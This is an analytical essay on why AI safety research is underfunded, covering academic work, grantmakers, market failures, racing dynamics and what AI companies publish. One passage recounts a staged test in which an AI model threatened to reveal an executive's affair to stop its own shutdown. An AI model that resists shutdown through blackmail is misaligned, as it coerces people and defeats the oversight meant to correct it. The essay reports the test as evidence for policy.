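Leech argued in 2020 that AI safety was less neglected than its supporters thought, because they counted only people who said they worked on it. Researchers at universities study how to make models robust, how to see what goes on inside them and how machines can learn what people want. Most of them aren't thinking about systems that match or exceed people at most tasks, but some of their results may help anyway. Leech's estimate of the share of academic AI research that is relevant is

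(*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

- *C* is the share of AI research that is about capabilities.
- *CS* is the share of capabilities research that also helps with the safety of present systems.
- *S* is the share of AI research that is about the safety of present systems.
- *SL* is the share of work on present safety that also helps with highly capable systems.

Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at between 84,000 and 103,000. As an illustration, suppose there are 90,000, and *C* is 90%, *CS* is 5%, *S* is 2% and *SL* is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.65%, or 585 researchers. Leech assumed that such work is 80% less useful per unit than work aimed directly at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of 117 dedicated researchers. A review of AI safety work in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, so academia would have roughly doubled the field. But if *SL*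 is 1%, academia adds the equivalent of only 12 dedicated researchers.

In the most detailed reply, a commenter accepts that some academic work helps but thinks an 80% discount is far too small. The commenter argues that alignment needs focused attention and that people working on something else rarely solve its core problems. Leech listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, including adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs designed to fool it. He also named two results from dedicated safety researchers in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. The commenter guesses that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the valuable work.

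Another reply is that the same argument would make almost any field look crowded. Thousands of academics study animals, and some of their findings bear on whether animals can suffer, but it would be strange to conclude that animal welfare isn't neglected. Leech himself didn't think his estimate changed the priority of AI safety, because the field would still be very small relative to its importance.

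Both sides are partly right, because academia's contribution varies by problem. Academics work directly on adversarial robustness, so a count that leaves them out is too low. But most academic AI research probably contributes very little to detecting aims that a capable system conceals. Counting by type of work, as *ITN 201* recommends, therefore works better than applying a single discount to all academic research.

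### Money, people, computing power and projects

In 2025 the funders in the table committed about $450,000 for each person in McAleese's count. In 2026 the figure is nearly $1.3 million for each of the 1,400 people in the extended estimate. Many grants cover several years and many of the people work for companies or governments, so these figures aren't salaries. Still, funding is growing much faster than staff. Coefficient reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its own impact.

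According to lukeprog, the scarcest people are grantmakers, who find and assess projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and if the post stays empty, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job. Both writers work at Coefficient and were encouraging people to apply, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage.

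The blogger Scott Alexander questioned why a funder with so much money needed more staff to make grants, and named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. lukeprog gave three reasons, only the last of which is a shortage of grantmakers: some organisations want money from other sources, some would spend the extra money on work below Coefficient's standard, and others are waiting for a grantmaker to have time to assess them.

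Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, calculated that there were about 28 safety workers for every grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten workers, each grantmaker has about three organisations to look after, which seems manageable. He suggested that some grantmakers should do research or run projects instead. The grantmaker who had disputed his headcount replied that much of the job is now bringing in people who don't yet work on AI safety, so the number of existing workers is a poor measure of the workload. Finding a founder and helping set up an organisation takes far more time than renewing a grant.

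This reply is plausible, but if it is right, the shortage is of founders rather than grantmakers. Coefficient's Project Tailwind is looking for founders of new safety organisations. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams. Funders rarely offer newcomers this much unless good founders are hard to find.

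Young applicants, on the other hand, seem plentiful. Alexander complained that organisations say they desperately need people and then reject thousands of very smart ones. lukeprog says Coefficient hires people straight from university, but can take only so many before it needs more experienced managers. The shortage is therefore mainly of people who can lead, supervise or judge research, and money can't produce them quickly.

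One quicker way is to recruit people who are already senior in another field. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, is founding an institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety, with an initial $10 million from Coefficient. It aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. We don't yet know how well their skills will carry over.

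Computing power limits some projects more than others. Resolution needs it for small and medium-sized experiments and to run AI systems that help with mathematical reasoning, but plans no large training runs. Coefficient is encouraging other organisations to ask for larger computing budgets and offer higher salaries. Safety researchers inside AI companies may have to compete with paying customers for computing power. Anthropic runs all its work on a single pool of computers and says that customers want more than it can supply. It doesn't disclose how it divides the pool.

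### Problems with few people

McAleese's 2025 list gives some idea of which areas technical researchers work in. About 120 people worked at organisations that mainly study the inner workings of models, and 100 at organisations that mainly test models for dangerous abilities. Organisations focused on AI control, which tries to prevent harm from a system even if it is misaligned, had 11 people, as did those focused on how several AI systems behave together. Those working on the mathematical theory of ideal agents had 8. The categories are crude, because the list gives each organisation only one and puts all of Google DeepMind's researchers under "miscellaneous". The counts also go out of date quickly. Redwood, which had 10 of the 11 people in AI control, has since received more than $70 million.

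Perhaps so few people work on the theory of ideal agents because it proved too hard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on it for years and had stopped doing technical research by 2025.

There is better evidence of a gap when a funder wants to pay for a project but can't find anyone to run it. lukeprog says there are dozens of these projects, including more specialised outside auditors, a credible scorecard for AI companies and technology for checking that countries or companies keep to an agreement about AI. Another is developing better ways to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Only one organisation on McAleese's list, with four people, worked mainly on this.

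*Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* also asks for more technical work on governance, such as research on how a government could enforce limits on computing power or how an auditor could inspect a model without making it easier to steal. This work requires people who understand both engineering and policy.

Funders' preferences affect which other problems researchers work on. When Open Philanthropy (2025) invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, it marked the areas it favoured, including ways of tricking models into harmful behaviour, and warned that it would set a high bar for certain others. A researcher with a good idea in one of the high-bar areas has few other funders, because Coefficient accounts for more than half of the expected money in 2026.

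## Why socially valuable research goes unfunded

Coefficient can decide which safety problems get money because companies and governments, which pay for most of the world's research, have left much of safety research to donors. That may be because the work isn't worth paying for, but economists have found several reasons why companies and governments pass over research that would be worth its cost to society. None of these reasons is specific to AI, and the best evidence for them comes from medicine.

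### Benefits that go to others

Suppose a research project would cost a company £10 million, and its results would be worth a total of £30 million to everyone who used them. Rivals would copy the main idea within a year and customers would get part of the benefit through lower prices, so the company expects to earn only £6 million. It drops the project, and society misses out on a net gain of £20 million.

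The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) gave the classic accounts of this problem. Spillovers, a kind of externality, are benefits that reach people who didn't pay for the research. Nelson argued that companies would do the right amount of applied research if they could predict the results and capture their full value. The more basic the research, the less they can do either. Arrow pointed out that knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers can't tell what an idea is worth until they have heard it, and by then they have it for free. Patents help, but they keep some people from using an idea that could have spread at no extra cost.

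How much companies underspend on research depends on how quickly returns diminish. A company stops spending when the next pound would earn it less than a pound. If it captures a fifth of the value of its research and returns are logarithmic, it will spend a fifth of the amount that would be best for society. If returns follow a square-root curve, which Wagner-Döbler found in young fields, it will spend only a twenty-fifth.

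Some spillovers take decades to appear. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) explains that researchers can combine each new idea with all the earlier ones, so a discovery may raise the return on work that other people do much later. This is the standard argument for public funding of research. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reviewed several serious theoretical objections to such funding but still concluded that markets alone would underinvest in scientific and technological knowledge.

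### Profit and the direction of research

Even if total spending is adequate, the money may go to the wrong problems. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) models an economy in which companies and scientists can develop either of two technologies that do a similar job, such as preventing a disease and treating it. They choose the more profitable one, which may be less useful. One reason is that prices leave out some harms, such as pollution. Another is that products differ in their markup, the amount by which the price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. A high markup attracts research even if the product does little good. Acemoglu's example is the melanoma drug Yervoy, which extends life by about four months and went on sale at $120,000 for four doses.

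Acemoglu then made rough estimates for health care. In a sample of 71 new technologies, a dollar spent on prevention bought about 60% more healthy life than a dollar spent on treatment. But companies that specialised in treatment charged about 170% more than marginal cost, compared with 46% for those in prevention. The difference in markups alone implies that the best ratio of curative to preventive technology is less than half the actual ratio. Correcting the ratio would be worth 5% to 6% of health care consumption. Acemoglu advises "ample caution" about these figures, partly because company accounts don't separate one line of business from another.

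Research responds only weakly to need. Using data on 279 diseases in 193 countries, Acemoglu estimated that a 1% increase in the burden of a disease in a country leads to 0.11% more medical research on it. At that rate, doubling a disease's burden would increase research on it by only about 8%. Sales also influence research. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs* reports that about half of all randomised drug trials in 2017 were for cancer drugs, and suggests that the high returns on these drugs may have drawn research away from other diseases.

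Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, applied this reasoning to catastrophic risks in his May 2026 Giblin Lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction*. Whoever develops a more capable AI system keeps much of the profit, but many of the benefits of a new safeguard go to rivals and later generations. Leigh concludes that markets will produce too much dangerous capability relative to the capacity to defend against it. The argument is weaker for safeguards that customers notice and will pay for.

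### Payoffs that come too late

Companies have less reason to start research that takes a long time to pay off. Managers may be impatient, and patents make the problem worse. An American patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually file for one soon after discovering a drug. If the trials take 15 years, only five years of protection are left.

This kind of neglect is hard to measure because nobody can count the drugs that companies never developed. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found a way to study it in cancer research. American regulators normally want evidence that a cancer drug lengthens life. This evidence comes quickly for advanced cancers, because most patients would otherwise die soon, but it can take a decade or more for early ones. For example, a biotechnology company paid for a 3-year trial for prostate cancer that had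 spread, while the government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for early prostate cancer, both published in 2011.

Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patient survival data. They found nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, which about 10% of patients survive for five years, and about 6,000 for localised cancers, which about 70% survive. Only about 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer.

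This pattern could also arise because patients want drugs for deadly cancers more, or because early cancers are harder to treat. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which regulators accept blood cell counts as a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measure that stands in for survival. Among these cancers, the ones with longer survival did not have fewer trials. Blood cancers might be easier to study, but the deadliest ones, for which the quicker measure saves little time, had about as many trials as other equally deadly cancers.

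Society also gains from quick results, so some preference for short projects is justified. To find out whether companies favor them too strongly, Budish and colleagues compared private trials with public ones. When the five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9% fewer public trials and 13% fewer private ones. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were public. About half of all the trials had no recorded sponsor, which could bias the comparison if private sponsors were more likely to go unrecorded for some cancers than for others. According to Medical Xpress (2015), Williams doesn't think companies are doing anything wrong, given their incentives.

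Budish and colleagues also estimated that if survival for other cancers had improved as it did for blood cancers between 1973 and 2003, the five-year survival rate would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. That would have added about 1.07 years of life per patient, or 890,000 years in total for Americans diagnosed in 2003. At $100,000 a year, those years are worth $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate includes the value of getting any drug sooner, so it doesn't measure the companies' bias alone.

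*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* claims to contradict the finding, because companies mostly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and patients with three of these four often survive for a long time. Both results can be true, because these cancers are also very common. Budish and colleagues accounted for the number of patients, and their finding also held when they compared different stages of a single cancer.

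Precautions for highly capable AI systems also bring their benefits late if those systems are decades away. If the systems are only a few years away, the wait is shorter than for many drugs, so the delay explains little of the neglect.

### Costs at home, benefits everywhere

Governments can fund research that companies don't, and they have good reason to if the benefits stay in the country. But protection from a global catastrophe is a global public good. The Future of Humanity Institute's 2014 brief points out that even a large country would capture only a small proportion of the value of this work, so each country has a reason to wait for others to fund it.

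Climate change shows how far national and global benefits can differ. Acemoglu uses an estimate that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $185 of damage worldwide, of which about $26, or 14%, falls on the United States. A US government that counted only domestic damage would reject any measure that cost more than $26 a tonne. In his estimates for car technology, domestic damage alone would justify cutting the ratio of fossil-fuel to clean technology to about half its present level, while worldwide damage would justify almost ending fossil-fuel innovation.

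For research to prevent human extinction, we can take each country's share of the benefit to be its share of the world's population. Suppose that returns are logarithmic and the best total for the world is $100 billion. This table shows what each country would spend if it considered only its own people and nobody else paid:

| Country | Share of world population | Spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
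| India | 18% | 18 |
| China | 17% | 17 |
| United States | 4% | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 0.8% | 0.8 |
| Australia | 0.3% | 0.3 |

Once India had spent its $18 billion, another dollar of spending would be worth less than a dollar to every country, so the others would pay nothing and the world would spend $18 billion in total instead of $100 billion. If we measured the benefits by what people would pay for them, rich countries would have larger shares. If the American share were a quarter, roughly the country's share of world output, the United States would spend $25 billion by itself, and the world would still be $75 billion short.

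But free-riding can't explain all of the neglect. Shulman and Thornley counted only the benefits to Americans, and their package of measures still passed a cost-benefit test. If they are right, the American government is neglecting work that would be worth its cost even if no other country contributed.

The Future of Humanity Institute adds that, for some threats, a single country that refuses to cooperate can endanger everyone. This is a bigger problem for rules than for research, because a country that doesn't pay for research can't spoil the results, though it can refuse to use them.

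### What voters and politicians reward

Most of the people who would benefit from preventing extinction may not have been born yet. As Leigh says, they can't vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, so their interests count only if living people care about them. This explains why governments don't spend as much as longtermists would like, but not why they spend less than the safety of living voters seems to justify.

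One reason is that nobody sees a disaster that didn't happen. If a government tightens access to dangerous pathogens and no outbreak follows, it can't show voters that the policy worked, but everyone can see it respond to a crisis. Leigh adds that individual voters have little reason to study remote risks, because one person has hardly any influence over them. Short election cycles also give politicians little reason to pay for benefits that will come after they leave office.

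The 2014 brief also cites lobbying as a cause. The costs of regulation fall on regulators and a few industries, while the benefits are spread over everyone, so most of the lobbying is against regulation. This is a good explanation for weak regulation, the brief's main concern, but a less convincing one for unfunded research. Few groups oppose research grants, and scientists and universities lobby for more of them. Neither the brief nor the lecture estimates how much research these political pressures prevent.

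### Disasters nobody remembers

Insurers and fire services know from long experience how likely a house fire is (about 1 in 300 a year, according to Leigh) and can plan accordingly. There is no such record for human extinction. The Future of Humanity Institute observes that a risk tends to get attention after a disaster of the same kind, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it.

The brief also compares this with an ordinary market, where a few investors who foresee something unprecedented can bet on it, and prices will reflect their judgement even if nobody else has thought about it. Paying for a global public good is much harder, because governments have to agree on how large the risk is. The same difficulty affects one of the brief's proposals, that institutes doing potentially dangerous research should have to insure against catastrophic accidents. Insurance would give them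 a reason to consider harm to other people, but insurers would have to set the premium without any record of past losses.

Even when people remember earlier disasters, they may not prepare for the next one. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people, and SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika were recent warnings. Leigh notes that many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020. The lack of a precedent therefore only partly explains neglect.

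Official estimates of unprecedented risks could just as easily be too high as too low, since there is no record to check them against. Leigh worries that they may be too low, but his better argument is that uncertainty favours prevention, because nobody can try again after extinction.

Experiments can partly make up for the lack of precedent. Leigh describes a simulation by Anthropic in which a model that handled a company's email discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, and most other leading models usually chose blackmail too. A staged test is weaker evidence than a real accident, but it gives officials a specific result to respond to.

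### Scientists' careers

University scientists don't need to sell a product, but they do need jobs and grants. Most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first, which can draw too many people to the same problem. Suppose ten teams are working on a question, and each has the same constant chance of answering it every month. If one team alone would take ten years on average, all ten would take one year, and nine would take about six weeks longer. The tenth team has a 1 in 10 chance of getting most of the credit, although it brings the answer forward by only about six weeks on average.

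Young scientists need to publish papers before their contracts run out, so a project likely to produce modest results may look better to them than an important question that might yield nothing. Showing that a safety method doesn't work could save other researchers years, but it is unlikely to lead to a professorship. Unlike established fields, a new field may have no journals, academic posts or senior people who can judge an application.

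Scientists' own preferences are another possible cause, though there is less evidence for it than for the others. Acemoglu says scientists may favor topics because they find them exciting or can build a reputation on them. He suspects that AI researchers neglect tools that would help workers because they admire programs that match human performance. He leaves such preferences out of his estimates because it is hard to tell objectively whether enthusiasm for a topic is only a fad. But he cites a study he wrote with David Yang and Jie Zhou, which found that incentives imposed from above had significantly distorted the direction of academic research in China.

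### How much these causes explain

These causes can keep people away from a problem that isn't hopeless, so the small size of the AI safety field is only weak evidence that its problems can't be solved. But we can't infer from these causes how much money is missing or whether AI safety is the most underfunded problem. Leigh applies the same reasoning to engineered pandemics, and most of it also fits climate change and new antibiotics.

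These fields may be underfunded for the same reasons, so moving a grant from one of them to AI safety could do more harm than good. The causes also describe how research is funded without donors. If philanthropists do commit $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, they may close the gap for some problems, even with the incentives of companies and governments unchanged.

A market failure doesn't guarantee that governments would do better. Acemoglu accepts that officials may be worse than markets at choosing the direction of research, so he concentrates on distortions that they could measure without special technical knowledge. Officials can measure carbon emissions this way reasonably well, but not the risk of an AI catastrophe, because experts' estimates of its probability differ by several orders of magnitude.

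Rewards for results may not encourage early research either. *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, a critique of a plan for governments and donors to commit to buying future vaccines, cites a study of the vaccine industry by the economist Amy Finkelstein. She found that each extra $1 of expected annual revenue led companies to spend 6 cents more a year on research. Only large companies responded, by testing vaccines that had already been discovered.

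### Where somebody paid anyway

Public money overcame several of these obstacles in heart disease. The American government funded the Framingham Heart Study for decades. No company had much reason to pay for it, since most of the benefit would have gone to its competitors. The study found that high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol were major risk factors. Regulators came to accept both as surrogate endpoints, so companies could test drugs without waiting for patients to have heart attacks. Budish and colleagues note that the age-adjusted death rate from heart disease has halved since 1968, and that much of the fall is due to better drugs.

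Cancer prevention has had a few similar successes. By the time of the cancer study, American regulators had approved six drugs for preventing cancer, all of which relied on either surrogate endpoints or mainly public funding. For example, a publicly funded trial showed that tamoxifen, already sold as a cancer treatment, could prevent breast cancer in women at high risk.

But a surrogate endpoint can mislead researchers if it doesn't track what patients need. UCSF's *Study methods make the drug pipeline, and the methods are lacking* reports that two-thirds of the cancer drugs approved between 1992 and 2019 relied on surrogate endpoints, and that only a third of those have since been shown to lengthen or improve patients' lives. Tests of AI precautions on today's weaker models could mislead researchers in the same way.

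Asteroid detection is an even closer parallel to AI safety, because it protects the whole world, including people not yet born, from something nobody alive has experienced. Leigh says the risk has fallen in recent decades as astronomers have improved their methods. Chevalier roughly estimates that the American programme halved the risk to the country, at a cost of about $3 billion over ten years.

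The search for dangerous asteroids was easier to fund than AI safety research. One country could pay for it without waiting for the others, and no large industry lost money because of it. Astronomers can also show taxpayers what they have found, give the date of a possible impact and, as with 2024 YR4, rule it out with more measurements. A rich donor can also pay for AI safety research without anyone else's agreement, but nobody can yet count the dangerous systems still to come or measure how much of the risk the research has removed.

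## Which AI safety problems companies leave to others

AI companies fix many safety faults because doing so is profitable. A donor who funded the same repairs would achieve very little, so outside funding is more useful for problems that companies have little reason to solve themselves.

### What a company pays for willingly

Language models sometimes state invented facts with complete confidence. A chatbot that makes up a refund policy embarrasses the company that uses it, and banks hesitate to rely on such a system for their core business. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that AI companies are all working on this problem because whoever solved it would gain a large advantage over competitors. Trout works for a company that insures AI products and has an interest in the paper's main proposal, compulsory insurance, but this argument doesn't depend on that proposal.

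Some safety research has greatly helped companies improve their products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also made chatbots far more helpful, and companies have refined it ever since.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which describes three outside pressures on a company to invest in safety: customers, courts and regulators. Companies would invest as much in safety as is best for society if customers knew exactly how dangerous each product was and paid less for riskier ones, and if markets otherwise worked well. Many people at AI companies also want to avoid doing harm. Askell and colleagues mostly ignore this motive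 to study a worst case, but they warn that treating companies as purely selfish can help make them so.

In practice, customers know much less than this. Most buyers of an AI system can't judge its safety, just as airline passengers can't judge the software that flies the plane. Buyers can wait to see which systems cause accidents, but that works badly when the accidents are irreversible. The company may also be overconfident about its own product. These incentives therefore work best for faults that are frequent and easy to notice.

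### Where the incentive ends

Products can harm people who didn't buy them. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as drivers. When a court buys a biased program to predict which defendants will reoffend, the program harms the defendants. In 2018, Microsoft asked for regulation that would make companies invest in safeguards for facial recognition. Without such rules, a company that builds good safeguards may spend more on them than it earns back.

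An accident can also do more damage than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is $100 million. For society, a $300 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth more than three times its cost, but the owners would lose money by paying for it.

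Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout tested the leading AI developers against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and found that the technology giants could pay it but many of the start-ups might not. The start-ups have grown since, and for Anthropic, $20 billion is now a little over 1% of its value at listing. But $20 billion would cover only 2,000 deaths at $10 million per life, and the catastrophes that worry safety researchers would kill far more people. Companies have even less reason to be careful if they expect a rescue, and Trout adds that governments may come to see AI as too important to let its developers fail.

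Extinction would kill a company's owners too, which gives them a personal reason to prevent it. But they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk, so this reason is much weaker than society's.

Rivals can copy research results, and Trout thinks this matters most for exploratory safety research. Improving an established training method costs a company relatively little and helps its next product. Inventing a kind of AI system with a mathematical guarantee of safety might take years and fail. The developer would pay the whole cost in advance, and its competitors could use much of what it learned. Trout infers from this that companies do too little exploratory work, but doesn't measure the shortfall.

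Companies may also neglect dangers that lie beyond their next product. A start-up has to show investors that its revenue is growing, and preventing a rare disaster several years from now does little for this year's sales. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that progress on usefulness is also easier to see. Users say within days whether a new model is better, but nobody can easily observe that a catastrophe has become less likely.

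Trout finds some support for this in the survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. When the question listed biased decisions as one example of safety research, about as many respondents wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The evidence is fairly weak, because the survey measured opinions, not spending, and respondents may have cared less about bias.

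### Racing

Competition can make a company less careful than it would be on its own. The best-known model of this is by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). In a simple version, two companies race to build the same powerful system. Each chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 100, the percentage chance that its system will cause no disaster if it wins. Each point of precaution reduces the company's speed by one point. The winner gets a prize worth 100 unless there is a disaster, and the loser gets nothing.

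Suppose company A starts 20 points ahead of company B and chooses a precaution level of 50. B can overtake A with any level below 30. If B chooses 29, it has a 29% chance of the prize, which is better than certain defeat. To stay ahead, A has to cut its precautions to 20, where B can't overtake it even by taking none. A then wins the race with an 80% chance of disaster, although it would have chosen 100 without a competitor.

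With a lead of 60 points, A could choose a precaution level of 60. The danger also falls if losing is less bad. Suppose the loser gets 50 whenever the winner's system is safe. B then has no reason to overtake unless A's level is above 40, so A can choose 40 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The percentages come from made-up inputs, but the example shows why a race is most dangerous when it is close and the winner shares none of the prize.

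In this last case, both companies would gain from an agreement to take full precautions. A's expected payoff would rise from 40 to 100 and B's from 20 to 50. But if A took full precautions, B could do better by breaking the agreement and winning with a level of 79. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. They think companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain little by cheating and lose little when a rival cheats. Companies could agree on safety standards and still compete on everything else.

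The argument assumes that companies profit from being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they often don't, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and has a better idea of what customers and regulators want. Drug companies also gain by selling a product early, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers have set a minimum standard. If so, AI companies held to a similar standard could race without neglecting safety.

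*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which companies buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A company's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and a disaster hurts everyone. Better performance may make a system harder to keep safe. For example, suppose safety and performance each rise with the square root of the computing power spent on them, and the odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to safety divided by the square of performance. If a company doubles the computing power it spends on both, odds of 10 to 1 fall to about 7 to 1, so its chance of causing a disaster rises from 9% to 12%. In such cases, cheaper computing power makes the race more dangerous.

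A very large subsidy to one company puts it so far ahead that it can make its system almost perfectly safe, but a small one can increase the danger. This often happens even when the money goes to a company that is somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival, meaning that it thinks safety is harder to achieve. Jensen and colleagues found these results by computer for particular input values, assuming that the companies know each other's strengths and can't leave the race. The subsidy they model is cheap computing power, which a company can use for anything. A donor who paid only for safety research could avoid the problem, unless the company then cut its own safety budget.

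### Companies that build on another company's model

Many AI products run on a model that another company trained. Tsoy gives the example of several travel agencies that use the same provider's model to answer customers. After the provider does some safety training, each agency negotiates a fee, adds safety training with its own data and competes with the others for customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, that agency bears the cost.

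Suppose five agencies offer services that are halfway between unrelated and identical. According to Tsoy's equations, if one agency cuts its costs by making its chatbot safer, its own profit rises about 2.3 times as much as the five agencies' combined profit, because it takes sales from the other four. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than the five would choose if they acted together.

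But this is too much only from the industry's point of view. If we also count what customers gain from cheaper services, the same equations imply that the five agencies spend slightly too little. With more agencies, or more similar services, they can spend too much by this measure too. Neither measure includes the harm that accidents do to customers, so the model doesn't show that companies spend more on safety than is good for society.

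The provider, by contrast, can lose money on safety work that is worth more than it costs. Suppose extra safety training would cost it £1 million and save the five agencies £300,000 each, or £1.5 million in total. If the provider can recover only half of those savings through higher fees, it loses £250,000 by doing the work. The agencies would be happy to pay for the training together, but each negotiates its fee separately. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the provider and recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

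Tsoy gets these results by assuming, for simplicity, that the companies using the AI model are identical, that none of them can use it to drive the others out of business, and that accidents become steadily rarer as safety training increases. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, so the analysis is useful for thinking about bad advice and offensive answers, but not about precautions for highly capable systems.

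### What three companies published

Published papers give some idea of which problems companies have chosen to work on. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and put each in the category that fitted best:

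| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback, including scalable oversight | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability, or working out how a model reasons from its internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| New kinds of AI system designed to be safe | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
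| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 |
| Control of systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

The first four categories contain 69 of the 80 papers, and most of them fit the companies' interests well. Human feedback makes chatbots more helpful, robustness lets companies sell AI for high-stakes uses such as surgical robots, and tests for dangerous abilities help satisfy regulators. Incentives don't fully explain the work on mechanistic interpretability, since few customers notice progress in it. Anthropic wrote most of the papers on it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Anthropic's values and history, although good work in the area also helps a company recruit researchers.

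Companies have reasons to avoid building deliberately misaligned models. The results may alarm the public and encourage regulation, and a company that has shown how its products could be dangerous is more likely to lose a negligence case if one of them later does harm. When several companies' systems interact badly, it is hard to say who is to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent it. Companies also have less reason to work on new kinds of AI system, which would take years to develop and might be less capable at first.

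The survey can't count work that companies don't publish, and they have good reason to keep some robustness research secret because it could help attackers. The survey's rules also excluded Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests of how AI systems cooperate, partly because its title didn't contain the right search terms, so the count of zero papers on interacting systems is too low. Counting papers also gives a minor result the same weight as a breakthrough.

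The survey is more than two years old and should be read as a record of its time. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three areas: deliberately misaligned models, interacting systems and new kinds of AI system. They thought Anthropic might be an exception for misaligned models, since its researchers had pioneered that work. Anthropic has since published the simulation in which models resorted to blackmail. It tested ordinary models rather than deliberately misaligned ones, but the company was still willing to publish alarming results about its own product.

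Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to do more research on control if outsiders showed it was promising. Redwood Research is now well funded, so the zero in the table is a poor measure of how neglected control is today.

Even in 2024, a problem with few company papers could still have funding from elsewhere. The British government had committed £59 million to a programme on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, part of a category with only two company papers. Companies can also publish little on a problem because it is too hard, which may be true of the theory of ideal agents, part of the same category.

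### Correcting mistakes after an accident

A company with an incentive to be safe may still not act on it in time. Trout cites press reports that leading AI companies rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or finished them only after releasing the model. In 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its team working on how to control systems more capable than people. These examples suggest neglect but don't measure it, and some of the work moved elsewhere when one of the team's two leaders went to Anthropic to continue similar research.

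Companies may correct themselves after a bad enough accident. Trout's example is the American nuclear industry after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The accident damaged the reputation of every nuclear company, including those that had run their plants well. The plants' owners realised they were "hostages of each other" and set up an institute to inspect plants and spread good practice. They also set up a jointly owned insurer that covers only the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, though it works partly because the government can take away a plant's licence.

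Like nuclear companies, AI companies share a reputation, so a serious accident at one could turn the public and regulators against all of them. This gives them a reason to police each other, but so far they have done much less of this than the nuclear industry. Nuclear companies already had insurance and a strong interest in avoiding accidents before 1979, but they created institutions to police each other only after an accident that year.

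A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

Learning from accidents could work fairly well for practical safety engineering, where failures are usually visible and the industry survives to fix them. It is much less useful for precautions, because some failures can't be undone and a system that conceals its aims may not cause any small accidents for its makers to learn from.

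### What outside funders can add

Guest and colleagues advise governments and foundations to support research that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much it improves the usefulness of AI systems. Companies already have strong reasons to make their systems useful, so a grant for that purpose may only replace money they would have spent anyway.

Suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects that cost the same. A better way of training chatbots would reduce risk by 10 units, but companies would soon achieve 9 of those units without the grant. A method for detecting concealed aims would reduce risk by only 4 units, but no company plans to work on it. Detection is therefore the better choice, because the grant would reduce risk by 4 units rather than 1.

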